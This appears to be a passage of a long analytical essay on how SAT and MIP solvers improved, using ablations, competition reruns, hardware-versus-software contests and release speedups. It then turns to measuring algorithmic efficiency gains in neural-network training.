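Fleury and Kaufmann did not find the pattern they had expected, in which each feature would help most around the year of its invention and then stop mattering as every solver adopted it and the competition moved on to other problems. They concluded that the features influence each other too much for simple tests that turn them on and off to be useful.

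Inprocessing may still be useful despite these results. Even with all four features off, CaDiCaL could eliminate variables under the stricter limit and had several other ways to shorten clauses. Armin Biere had also tuned its default settings on problems from 2016 to 2018. A feature can also save a lot of time without changing how many problems the solver finishes.

One comparison in the same data does show a large effect. Two versions of CaDiCaL, labelled "truephase" and "falsephase", apparently always tried the same value first for every variable, and they solved only 3,340 and 3,251 problems. If that is what the labels mean, choosing the value well lets CaDiCaL solve over 400 more problems, a far larger gain than from the four features that Fleury and Kaufmann set out to study.

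A single change can still matter a lot on narrower sets of problems. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) tests a new two-stage method for deleting clauses on difficult problems about arithmetic circuits. The solver Kissat solved 60 problems with both stages, 56 with only the first and 53 with only the second. MiniSat solved 29, 22 and 21, respectively.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) examines why a tuned version of Kissat did so well on a family of problems called Zamkeller. Most of the improvement came from turning off two settings, one for variable elimination and one for simplification.

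## How much have SAT solvers improved since the 1990s on the same hardware?

The best SAT solver of 1992 can solve less than 4 percent of the problems from a recent competition, while the best solvers of the early 2020s solve about 70 percent on the same machine. Most of the evidence is counts like these, which can't be converted into a speedup factor, so SAT has no figure directly comparable to the 50-fold speedup of MIP solvers. About two thirds of the gain came by 2008, and researchers disagree about whether any breakthrough has come since.

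### New solvers on an old computer

Fichte and colleagues compared progress in software with progress in hardware by holding a contest between two teams. Team SW consisted of three new solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19) running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Team HW consisted of three solvers from 2003 (Forklift, siege and Jerusat) running on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem.

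The 200 test problems came from a set called set-asp-gauss, which other researchers had drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012 to cover a range of difficulty. Older sets were too easy, since Glucose solved almost every problem in one of them in under a second. Many newer competition problems were too large for the old computer.

Here are the numbers of problems solved in the latest version of the paper, from 2021:

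| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |

The old solvers on the old computer solved 41 problems on average. Replacing only the solvers raised the average to 92, replacing only the computer raised it to 91, and replacing both raised it to 186.

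Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware, but "about as much impact" would be a better summary. The result shows only that Team SW solved about as many of these 200 problems as Team HW. The best solver on each team solved 105, and the worst solved 72 for Team SW and 71 for Team HW. Fichte and colleagues also matched each solver against each opponent and gave Team SW four wins to three, although by their own counts it should be five to three, because MapleSat19 beat Jerusat by one problem. But if we count every problem that at least one member of a team solved, Team HW wins by 134 to 124.

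We can only roughly guess the speedup from the contest, which doesn't measure it. Koch and colleagues found that MIP software ran about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on an 870 MHz Pentium III. If the two computers in the SAT contest differ by a similar factor, the new solvers were around 20 times faster than the old ones on these problems on the same hardware. SAT solvers depend heavily on memory speed, so the true factor could be quite different.

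### Why the choice of 2003 matters

The computers in this contest are 20 years apart, but the solvers are only 13 to 16 years apart. More importantly, all three old solvers came after Chaff, the 2001 solver that made clause learning fast. Team HW would have lost badly with earlier solvers like SATO (2000) and satz (1998). Fichte and colleagues tested both outside the contest, and on the 2019 computer SATO solved 19 problems and satz solved 9.

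The faster computer barely helped these two solvers, which had solved 17 and 7 problems on the old one. It roughly doubled the number of problems solved by the solvers from 2003. If a search takes twice as long for each extra variable, a computer 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time. Clause learning often avoids this kind of growth, so solvers that use it gain more from a faster computer.

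Donald Knuth's solvers show the same difference. In the revised test, his DPLL program solved 6 problems on either computer, while his CDCL program solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. With preprocessing, the DPLL program solved 12 problems on the new computer, down from an odd count of 45 in the earlier version of the test.

Some of the software gain also seems to depend on new hardware. MapleSat19, which won the main competition of 2019, nearly matched Glucose on the new computer but solved 33 fewer problems on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern processors, which have large memory caches. However, the new computer's full capacity wasn't used in the contest, where solvers could use only one core and little of its 128 GB of memory.

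The first version of the paper, from 2020, had GRASP and zChaff on Team HW instead of Forklift and Jerusat, and Fichte and colleagues didn't check the solvers' answers. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues call that experiment "bogus". They found that both GRASP and zChaff reported a solution to a problem that has none, and that zChaff did so within 0.1 seconds, without making any guesses. They argued that correcting the errors would make Team SW look much better. The revised version dropped both solvers and checked the answers, but the replacements were stronger, so Team SW's lead in average problems solved shrank from 14 (94 against 80) to 1 (92 against 91).

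### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues tested 24 solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, on the problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. They ran every solver on the same type of machine, from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

The old programs needed almost 10,000 lines of patches to work. The 1992 winner, Boehm1, could read problems with at most 1,000 variables. Some solvers cut off long clauses without warning, which changes the problem and can produce a wrong answer. After the repairs, no solver gave a wrong answer on any of the six sets.

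Two later sets of slides by Biere, Fleury and colleagues give exact counts and add more solvers and problems. The table combines results from both, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023) and *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024). The last column covers a large collection of problems from the competition's 2022 anniversary track.

| Solver | Year | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
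|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | 2 | 19 | 14 | 831 |
| GRASP | 1997 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin | 2003 | 48 | 125 | 77 | 2,142 |
| SatELite-GTI | 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose | 2011 | 75 | 212 | 191 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 74 | 203 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
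| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 80 | 235 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 80 | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 80 | 245 | 284 | 3,953 |

GRASP solved fewer of the anniversary problems than Boehm1, a DPLL solver, even though GRASP had clause learning and Boehm1 did not. Clause learning mattered most in the MiniSat ablation, but MiniSat also had two improvements from Chaff: fast propagation and a rule for choosing guesses that took little computation. GRASP's rule took a lot of computation at every step. Clause learning seems to have needed Chaff's improvements before it could help much on large problems.

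### Where progress jumped

Chaff solved 920 more problems than GRASP, the largest step in the anniversary results. The best solver's total rose by about 180 problems a year from 2003 to 2008 and by about 70 a year from 2008 to 2021. Biere and colleagues describe slow progress in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

Progress stalled in some years and reversed in others. On the 2022 set, the winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 problems. On the anniversary set, the 2007 winner, RSat, solved 132 fewer problems than the MiniSat version that had won in 2006.

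Biere and colleagues link one major jump, around 2006, to the introduction of preprocessing. Their own counts make this doubtful. SatELite-GTI, which won in 2005, combined a preprocessor with MiniSat, and the slides also include the 2005 version of MiniSat without that preprocessor. We can add up the results on seven competition sets, from 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2023:

| Solver | Problems solved |
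|---|---|
| BerkMin (2003) | 476 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 821 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 814 |

Nearly the whole jump came with MiniSat itself, which shortened its learned clauses, scored variables better, and had other code improvements. Adding a preprocessor in 2005 hardly changed the number of problems solved. Preprocessing may still have saved time or become more useful later, since MiniSat included it by 2008 and improved a lot between 2006 and 2008.

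The next jump comes in 2016 on older problems and in 2019 on problems from 2021 and 2022. Biere and colleagues attribute it to more aggressive variable elimination, resetting the values that the solver tries first, and local search, which looks for a solution by changing a few variables at a time.

Local search can find a solution but can't prove that there is none, so it should help mainly on problems that have one. The anniversary results fit this. The 2021 winner solved 225 more problems with a solution than the 2019 winner did, but only 25 more without one. However, the change was more gradual than the list of winners suggests. On the 2022 set, Kissat solved 31 more problems than MapleSat19 but only 10 more than CaDiCaL, the runner-up in 2019.

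### The dispute over breakthroughs

Biere and colleagues built the Museum partly to answer the claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. They attribute this claim to Karem Sakallah, at a 2023 seminar, and to João Marques-Silva, in a 2019 invited talk titled "SAT: Disruption, Demise and Resurgence" (SAT Live, *Pragmatics of SAT invited talk annonced*, 2019). Sakallah and Marques-Silva invented GRASP, and Biere wrote several of the later winners, so each side has a reason to favour its own part of the history.

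The Museum's results clearly show that solvers kept improving. Kissat-MAB solved 3.7 times as many problems from the 2022 set as BerkMin did. Biere and colleagues say this disproves the view that there was "no major progress" in 20 years. But the claim they quote is about a breakthrough, and steady progress can produce a large gain without one.

If a breakthrough means a single step as large as Chaff, the results mostly support Sakallah and Marques-Silva. After 2008, no winner raised the record on the anniversary set by more than 183 problems, about a fifth of Chaff's gain over GRASP. The contest on old and new computers also showed small gains after 2008. On the 2019 computer, Forklift from 2003 solved 105 of the 200 problems, MiniSat from 2008 solved 173, and none of the three newest solvers solved more than 188.

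However, equal numbers of newly solved problems don't mean equal progress. The problems left in 2008 were those MiniSat couldn't solve in 5,000 seconds, and some may have needed a solver thousands of times faster. The three newest solvers together solved 198 of the 200 problems, so the count could hardly rise further. Comparing running times on hard problems might therefore make recent progress look larger, but a solver from 2001 would time out on most of them.

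The two sides may also have different uses in mind. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. MaxSAT programs often call a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. In that study, the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin on another task with many related formulas, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution.

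### How much depends on the test problems

All four Museum researchers had entered or organised SAT competitions, and one reviewer pointed out that good results for new solvers would serve their interests. Laurent Simon, a co-author of Glucose, had suggested that the way recent competitions choose problems might favour newer solvers. The 2011 set was meant to test this. Newer solvers won on that set too, but by less. Kissat-MAB solved about twice as many of its problems as BerkMin, compared with 3.7 times as many on the 2022 set.

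Developers tune their solvers on past competitions, so we can look for signs of tuning by comparing results on problems from before and after a solver's release. The 2022 winner was a descendant of Kissat from 2020:

| Test set | Kissat 2020 | 2022 winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 258 | 256 | −2 |
| 2020 | 248 | 277 | +29 |
| 2021 | 276 | 290 | +14 |
| 2022 | 276 | 281 | +5 |
| 2023 | 220 | 232 | +12 |

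The newer solver's developers could tune it on the problems from 2020 and 2021, which came out too late for the older solver's developers to use. The newer solver's average lead is about 22 problems on those two sets but only 8 or 9 on the sets from 2022 and 2023, which neither team had seen. Two sets of each kind aren't enough to be sure, but it looks as if more than half of the lead on the 2020 and 2021 sets came from tuning.

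Rankings can also change with the test set. In the original plot for the 2002 problems, MapleSat19 appears at the top, ahead of three newer winners, but the exact counts show all four tied at 80. The plot therefore isn't evidence that solvers got worse on old problems.

The 2023 competition is a much clearer example. Its winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, introduces new variables so that a few clauses can replace many. It solved 285 of the 400 problems in the 2023 set, while the 2022 winner solved only 232. On the 2022 problems, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272, fewer than the 2022 winner's 281. Even the 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 problems, more than any of the three Kissat-based winners from 2020 to 2022. Entrants must supply new test problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted ones that suited their own techniques.

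The choice of time limit can also skew the results. MapleCOMSPS switches to a different rule for choosing guesses after 2,500 seconds, and on the 2002 set it solves many problems very soon after the switch. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, it would have solved far fewer.

### Competition results since 2023

Kissat and its descendants have won every main track since 2024. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that a new version of Kissat won all three main-track gold medals that year, for problems with a solution, problems without one, and both together. The runners-up, also descended from Kissat, were far behind. In the Museum's 2024 results, the gain again depends heavily on the problem set. Compared with the 2020 version, a new Kissat solved 25 more of the 2022 problems, for a total of 301, and 70 more of the 2023 problems, for a total of 290.

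In 2025 the top three solvers were much closer together. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB first with 327 of 400 problems solved, followed by Kissat-public with 321 and Kissat-VSA with 317. The organisers listed 169 problems as having a solution, 169 as having none and 62 as unknown. The winner found solutions to 173, so it solved at least 4 of the unknown problems, and it missed at least 15 of the 338 whose status was known. The organisers had moved to new machines with 30 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, and several runs crashed after using about 20 GB.

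According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group that took part, the 2026 winner solved 276 problems. The winner combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that uses symmetries in a problem to avoid searching equivalent cases. The problems differ from year to year, so a change in the count, such as the drop from 327 to 276, doesn't show whether solvers got better or worse. Only rerunning old and new solvers on the same problems can show that, and the Museum's 2024 results don't include the 2025 and 2026 winners.

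The 2026 results also give some idea of how much extra hardware helps. The main-track winner had one core and 5,000 seconds per problem. A solver called Mallob solved 300 problems in the parallel track, with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 in the cloud track, with 800 cores and 200 seconds. If the tracks used the same problems, Mallob solved only 25 more in the cloud track than the main-track winner did with 1/32 of the total processor time, though Mallob had a much shorter time limit.

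## Did solver progress come from many small gains or a few large ones?

The answer depends on what we count as one gain. If we count releases, mixed-integer solvers made a few large jumps, and a single version of CPLEX accounts for more than a fifth of the improvement from 1991 to 2007. But that version combined more than twenty techniques, many of them decades old, and at least one later release consisted mainly of changes worth a few percent each. Some of those small gains came from enormous speedups on a handful of test problems. The case for one big idea is stronger in SAT, because clause learning changed the search method itself.

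### Counting releases

Bixby gives numbers for three of the eleven steps between CPLEX 1.2 and CPLEX 11 and shows the rest only in a chart. Dividing the chained total of 29,530 by those three gives the combined contribution of the other eight:

| Step | Speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 6.5 | just over 10 | 22% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | nearly 5.5 | 17% |
| 1.2 to 2.1 | 3.1 | 11% |
| Other eight steps together | about 173 | 50% |

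Three of the eleven releases produced half the total speedup on a log scale. If all eleven had contributed equally, each would have made the solver about 2.5 times faster and accounted for 9 percent of the log total. The other eight average a 1.9-fold speedup, even though they include CPLEX 6.0, which was arguably no better than the version before it.

These shares are rough because they depend on a total found by multiplying the speedups between successive versions, and that total is far larger than the speedup measured by comparing the same two versions directly. The tenfold speedup for version 6.5 could also be an underestimate. When only one of the two versions solved a model, Bixby counted 30,000 seconds for the version that failed, and version 6.5 solved many models that no earlier version could.

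Gurobi's early steps were smaller than CPLEX's largest two, but their exact size is uncertain. Bixby gave figures for four of them in 2012. The slides that Bixby presented in 2015 and those that Bixby presented in 2017 have different numbers for the same versions:

| Gurobi versions | 2012 slides | 2015 slides | 2017 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
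| 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5.0 to 6.0 | | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | | | 2.5 |

In the 2012 figures, version 3.0 looked like Gurobi's big breakthrough, accounting for 38 percent of the total speedup on a log scale, but in the 2017 slides it looked like an ordinary release. The average speedup per version is more stable. The six version-to-version speedups in the 2017 slides average a factor of about 1.9, the same as CPLEX's eight ordinary ones.

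Recent steps are smaller still. Gurobi reported MIP speedups of 13 percent for version 10.0 and 8.6 percent for version 11.0, or 24 and 12.4 percent on models that took more than 100 seconds. Gurobi's *From Speed to Scalability* gives about 16 percent on difficult models for version 13.0, and its *What's New* gives 26 percent for version 14.0, released in late 2026. Matching the single step from CPLEX 6.0 to 6.5 would take ten releases like 14.0, or 28 like 11.0. All of these are the vendor's own figures, and the test models have changed over the years, which could explain part of the apparent decline.

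A release is also an arbitrary unit, since a company decides what to put in it and when to ship it. If CPLEX's developers had split version 6.5 into five releases with equal speedups, each would have made the solver about 1.6 times faster, and none would have looked like a breakthrough.

### Thirty years of unused theory

The tenfold step came from what Bixby calls a theoretical backlog. For about thirty years, researchers published results that could have improved commercial MIP solvers, but the companies that sold those solvers used almost none of them. CPLEX's developers tried to include as many as possible in version 6.5.

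Some of this work had already succeeded in practice. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg added cuts and presolve to MPSX/370, IBM's commercial solver, for problems with only yes-or-no variables. In 1987 Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same with SCICONIC, another commercial solver, for general MIPs. Both teams solved real-world problems that had seemed intractable with ordinary branch-and-bound. But the versions on sale kept essentially the same MIP algorithms as in the 1970s and got faster only because computers and LP methods did.

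Bixby partly blames the stagnation on the success of the older codes, which were the first to make MIP useful in practice and came to dominate the field. They were also hard to build on. Most were closed systems that other programs couldn't easily call, written in assembler and tuned to one type of computer. Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, who used MPSX/370 for their work on the travelling salesman problem, complained that it was poorly suited to adding constraints during a run. CPLEX later made this much easier by offering its LP solver as a library that researchers could call from their own programs.

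Academic researchers, meanwhile, usually picked one NP-hard problem, studied which cuts suited it, and wrote a dedicated program to solve it, according to Koch and colleagues' history of academic solvers. These programs beat the general solvers until the late 1990s, so the people who knew most about cuts had little need for a better general solver.

They also believed that Gomory's cuts, the best-known general-purpose kind, didn't work. Cornuéjols quotes several experts from the period. George Nemhauser and Wolsey wrote that solvers often needed an extremely large number of these cuts. Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi ruled out "a marriage of classical cutting planes and tree search" for large problems.

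One objection was that a cut derived in one branch of the search may be wrong in another. Suppose a machine is available for 4 hours, and we can choose from two small jobs of 2 hours each and a large job of 3 hours. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$ be 1 if we do the first small job, the second small job and the large job, so that

$$2x_1+2x_2+3z\le4.$$

In the branch with $z=1$, only 1 hour is left, so a solver can derive the cut $x_1+x_2\le0$. But this cut is invalid in the branch with $z=0$, where both small jobs fit. A solver that kept separate cuts for each branch would need much more bookkeeping and would have to derive many cuts again.

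Lifting solves this by putting the fixed variable back into the cut with a suitable coefficient. Here it gives $x_1+x_2+2z\le2$. With $z=1$, this matches the original cut, and with $z=0$, it allows both small jobs. The lifted cut also improves the relaxation before any branching. Without the cut, the relaxation allows one small job and two thirds of the large one, which together use exactly 4 hours. The cut excludes this combination.

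Egon Balas, Sebastian Ceria and colleagues showed in *Gomory cuts revisited* (1996) that a simple lifting procedure deals with the problem for Gomory cuts. The paper also reports Ceria's 1993 experiments, in which the cuts let the solver finish more problems and shortened the average time on those it could already solve. On a couple of those, the solver was at least ten times faster. Cornuéjols says commercial solvers adopted Gomory cuts in 1999, while Bixby dates CPLEX 6.5 to 1998.

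Gomory cuts still needed work after the 1996 paper. In *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (2009), Cook, Dash and colleagues call that paper an important milestone, but explain that commercial solvers still limited the number of rounds of Gomory cuts, even when the bound was improving. This was because rounding errors can build up when each round uses the cuts from the one before. Their remedy is to round every number in the direction that can only weaken the cut. On twelve large travelling salesman problems that already had very strong problem-specific cuts, the extra Gomory cuts closed 19 percent of the remaining gap in the best case and about 3 percent or less in eight of the twelve.

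### How many ideas are in a tenfold speedup?

In the 2015 slides, Bixby lists the features of the generation of MIP codes that began in 1998. These include nine types of cut, twelve heuristics to try before the search starts, a fast form of node presolve, better branching rules and many small presolve steps. If twenty equally useful techniques had produced the tenfold speedup, each would have made the solver only 12 percent faster.

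In the later ablation of CPLEX, Gomory cuts alone sped up the solver by a factor of 2.5, while three other types of cut sped it up by 4 percent or less. If each idea is counted separately, the largest jump in the record therefore consists of a few fairly large gains and many small ones.

The backlog also means that a jump occurs when developers adopt the ideas, which can be decades after their discovery. A tenfold speedup spread over thirty years is only 8 percent a year, so if companies had added each technique soon after it appeared, the record might show steady progress and no jump in 1998. The experiments of 1983 and 1987 suggest that some of the techniques would have worked immediately, though Gomory cuts probably had to wait for the more stable LP codes of the 1990s.

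The second-largest step, from CPLEX 2.1 to 3.0, has a similar history. Bixby attributes it to the maturity of the dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke had proposed in 1954. The method suits branch-and-bound because each split only tightens a bound on one variable. The old LP solution violates the new bound, but the dual simplex method can start from that solution and usually repairs it in a few steps. Commercial codes had used the method this way since the 1970s. Around 1990, developers added better rules for choosing each step and faster calculations for tables that are mostly zeros. These changes made it a good general LP method too.

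Credit for that step is hard to assign. In the mid-1980s, most people thought the simplex method had little room left to improve. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a fast interior-point method, a competitor to simplex, which renewed interest in LP research generally. Bixby thinks this was partly responsible for the progress in simplex codes as well.

### Counting changes to the code

Release notes sometimes give a more detailed breakdown. IBM's list of improvements for CPLEX 12.5.1 and 12.6 contains ten changes, including the correction of a typo, that each improved performance by between 1 and 13 percent on models that took more than 100 seconds.

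The low ends of IBM's estimates for the ten changes multiply to a speedup of about 1.34, and the high ends to about 1.98. The measured speedup was 1.61, close to their geometric mean of 1.63. The ten changes therefore account for the whole gain without any large idea. They average about 5 percent each, and even a change worth the full 13 percent would account for only about a quarter of the gain on a log scale.

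The close match doesn't prove that the changes were independent, because some may have overlapped while changes missing from the list made up the difference. Still, nothing in the list suggests a hidden breakthrough. About 48 changes of 5 percent each would compound to a tenfold speedup.

Correcting the typo made the solver faster but added nothing to the theory of integer programming, which is a good reason to distinguish code changes from ideas. The correction presumably allowed an existing technique to work as intended, so part of one release's apparent progress may be a gain that an earlier release should have had.

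The growing size of solvers also suggests that small additions accumulated. Alexander Martin began writing the academic solver SIP in 1994, and by 1998 it performed about as well as CPLEX, which SIP used to solve its LPs. By 2012 its successor, SCIP, was part of a software suite with about 800,000 lines of code. That count overstates the size of the MIP solver because the suite also contains an LP solver and a modelling language. Still, Koch and colleagues write that one person could no longer produce a state-of-the-art solver as a PhD project.

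### Counting test problems

An average gain of 2 percent can mean that every model became slightly faster, or that one became a million times faster and the rest didn't change. Bixby's 2012 slides collect tricks of the second kind.

One of them corrects a flaw in branching. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a yes-or-no variable $b$ decides which of them can be positive:

$$x\le10b,\qquad y\le10(1-b).$$

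The solver splits on $b$. With $b=0$, $x$ must be 0, and with $b=1$, $y$ must be 0. But $x=y=0$ is possible in both branches, so if $b$ has no other role in the model, the solver examines the same plan twice. When many variables have this structure, the duplicates multiply. Requiring $x\ge1$ in the branch with $b=1$ removes the overlap without losing any plan.

This is the branching change mentioned earlier, which made one model, neos859080, at least a million times faster but typically saved only about 1 percent. It affected 35 of the 510 models in Gurobi's test set. Suppose neos859080 became exactly a million times faster and each of the other 34 became 1 percent faster. The average improvement then depends almost entirely on how we calculate it:

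| Average over all 510 models | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the speedups | 1,960 times faster |
| Geometric mean | 2.8% faster |
| Geometric mean without neos859080 | 0.07% faster |
| Median | no change |

In release notes, this trick would look like a typical small gain of 2.8 percent, although nearly all of that comes from one model. Twenty-five such tricks, each making a different model a million times faster, would double the solver's average speed while leaving 95 percent of the models almost unchanged. Mainly the users of those 25 models would consider it a breakthrough.

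Some tricks replace the whole algorithm. A MIPLIB model called p2m2p1m1p0n100 has 100 yes-or-no variables and a single constraint with a limit of 80,424. Gurobi first tries normal branch-and-bound for a while, then checks whether the model has this special form and, if so, estimates whether dynamic programming would be quicker. Dynamic programming builds a table of the totals the variables can reach, which takes roughly 100 × 80,424, or 8 million, simple operations. Gurobi 4.6 solved the model in 0.06 seconds, while a version of Xpress took 1,961 seconds. CPLEX took 671 seconds in version 12.3 and 2.36 seconds in version 12.4, a 284-fold speedup in one minor release.

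Presolve's use of remainders to simplify equations is another trick with a huge effect on very few models. Bixby says developers can find many such tricks just by staring at models.

Koch and colleagues observe that each new algorithmic idea now affects a smaller subset of problems than earlier ones did, but that every release still brings a significant improvement. Both can be true if developers keep finding enough ideas, or if the speedups on the affected problems are large enough. Because later ideas affect fewer problems, they can look minor in an average even when they are as clever as the earlier ones and as valuable to the people who need them.

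### The same counts for SAT

MIP solvers still use the branch-and-bound framework of 1960, with much better bounds, but SAT solvers replaced DPLL with a new search method based on clause learning. Chaff made clause learning fast in 2001, and two decades of refinement followed.

Chaff made the largest gain of any single solver, but it accounted for only 29 percent of the extra problems solved between GRASP and the 2021 competition winner on the SAT Museum's largest test set. The refinements accounted for the other 71 percent. These percentages aren't shares of the speedup on a log scale, because a count of solved problems doesn't show how much faster a solver became.

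Even the big step needed at least three ideas: clause learning, watched literals and a fast rule for choosing guesses. GRASP had only clause learning, which wasn't enough to beat the best solver of 1992 on that test set. SAT had a backlog of ideas too, since solvers didn't widely use variable elimination for preprocessing until about 45 years after it was introduced.

Individual features seem to add little to a modern solver like CaDiCaL, which solved almost as many problems with four of them turned off. The results of the 2023 competition winner suggest that, as with MIP, some gains are concentrated in a few families of problems.

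Clause learning's share of the total speedup also depends on the size of the problem, because its advantage over DPLL can grow exponentially with size. In the earlier invented example, it made solvers 26 times faster at size 200 and 6.9 million times faster at size 400. If later refinements made solvers another 20 times faster at every size, clause learning's log share would be 52 percent at size 200 and 84 percent at size 400. Its share therefore grows as people try to solve larger problems, even if the software stays the same.

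### The case for each answer

The case for a few large gains is strongest for SAT, where most of the later refinements depended on clause learning. For example, a solver that learns no clauses doesn't need rules for deleting them. Cutting planes have a similar role in MIP, though to a lesser extent. The two largest CPLEX steps gave a combined speedup of 55 times, and without them the chained speedup from 1991 to 2007 would fall from 29,530 to about 540.

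But the nine other releases, with an average speedup of about 2 each, combined for a speedup of 540, about ten times the 55 from the two famous ones. The tenfold jump also came from many techniques, and MIP solvers have kept improving since 1998 without another jump of that size. MIP progress is therefore better described as many small gains, with cutting planes as the main exception if we count them as a single idea. For SAT, I think one large change in the late 1990s and early 2000s made a long series of small gains possible.

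A more detailed history wouldn't completely settle the question, because the size of each gain depends on the order in which a solver adopts the techniques. For example, Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts provide much of the same speedup, so the one a solver adopts first will look like a large gain and the other will look like a small one.

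## What do decompositions of machine-learning progress find?

The most detailed decomposition so far attributes most of the efficiency gains in training language models between 2012 and 2023 to a new kind of network, the Transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. That study used the same training data throughout, but an experiment that varied the data found that, from 2019 to 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models less than a 4-fold gain. Both studies used small models, and neither covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

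### Compute-equivalent gain

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a large set of examples. Researchers measure the amount of computation used, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Since trained networks differ in performance as well as compute, researchers compare training methods by how much compute each needs to reach a chosen level of performance.

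The usual measure of a language model's performance is its loss on text outside the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that is given the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A probability of 50 percent gives 0.69 for a token and a probability of 10 percent gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

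The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new training method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function $f$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one reaches the same performance with

$$C_{\text{new}}=\frac{C}{f(C)}.$$

If the old method needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 25, the gain $f$ is 4. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as a fixed number, but it can depend on the amount of compute $C$. A method whose gain grows or shrinks with compute is a scale-dependent innovation.

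### The earlier totals

The first well-known total came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was to have the right label among the network's top five guesses for 79.1 percent of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could reach it with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved about 11-fold over the same period.

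Five networks in turn set the record for efficiency:

| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

No single step dominates, and each network combined several ideas. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as much compute. ShuffleNet v1 improved on AlexNet in both respects, with 3.8 times fewer passes and 5.5 times less compute per pass.

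Small choices can change the total substantially. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fell during training. This often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, which is as large as most of the steps in the table.

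For language models, the usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of historical models instead of retraining them. Gundlach and colleagues quote its result as a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with a doubling time of 8 months. These two numbers are slightly inconsistent, since doubling every 8 months for 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. At that rate, a 22,000-fold gain would take a little under ten years.

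Parker Whitfill argued in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025) that the true gain may be about ten times smaller. Groups with more efficient methods also tend to spend more on compute, so it is hard to tell from historical data alone which of the two made their models better.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 with experiments. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They adjusted the learning rate for each version of the network.

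| Newer choice | Older or alternative choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
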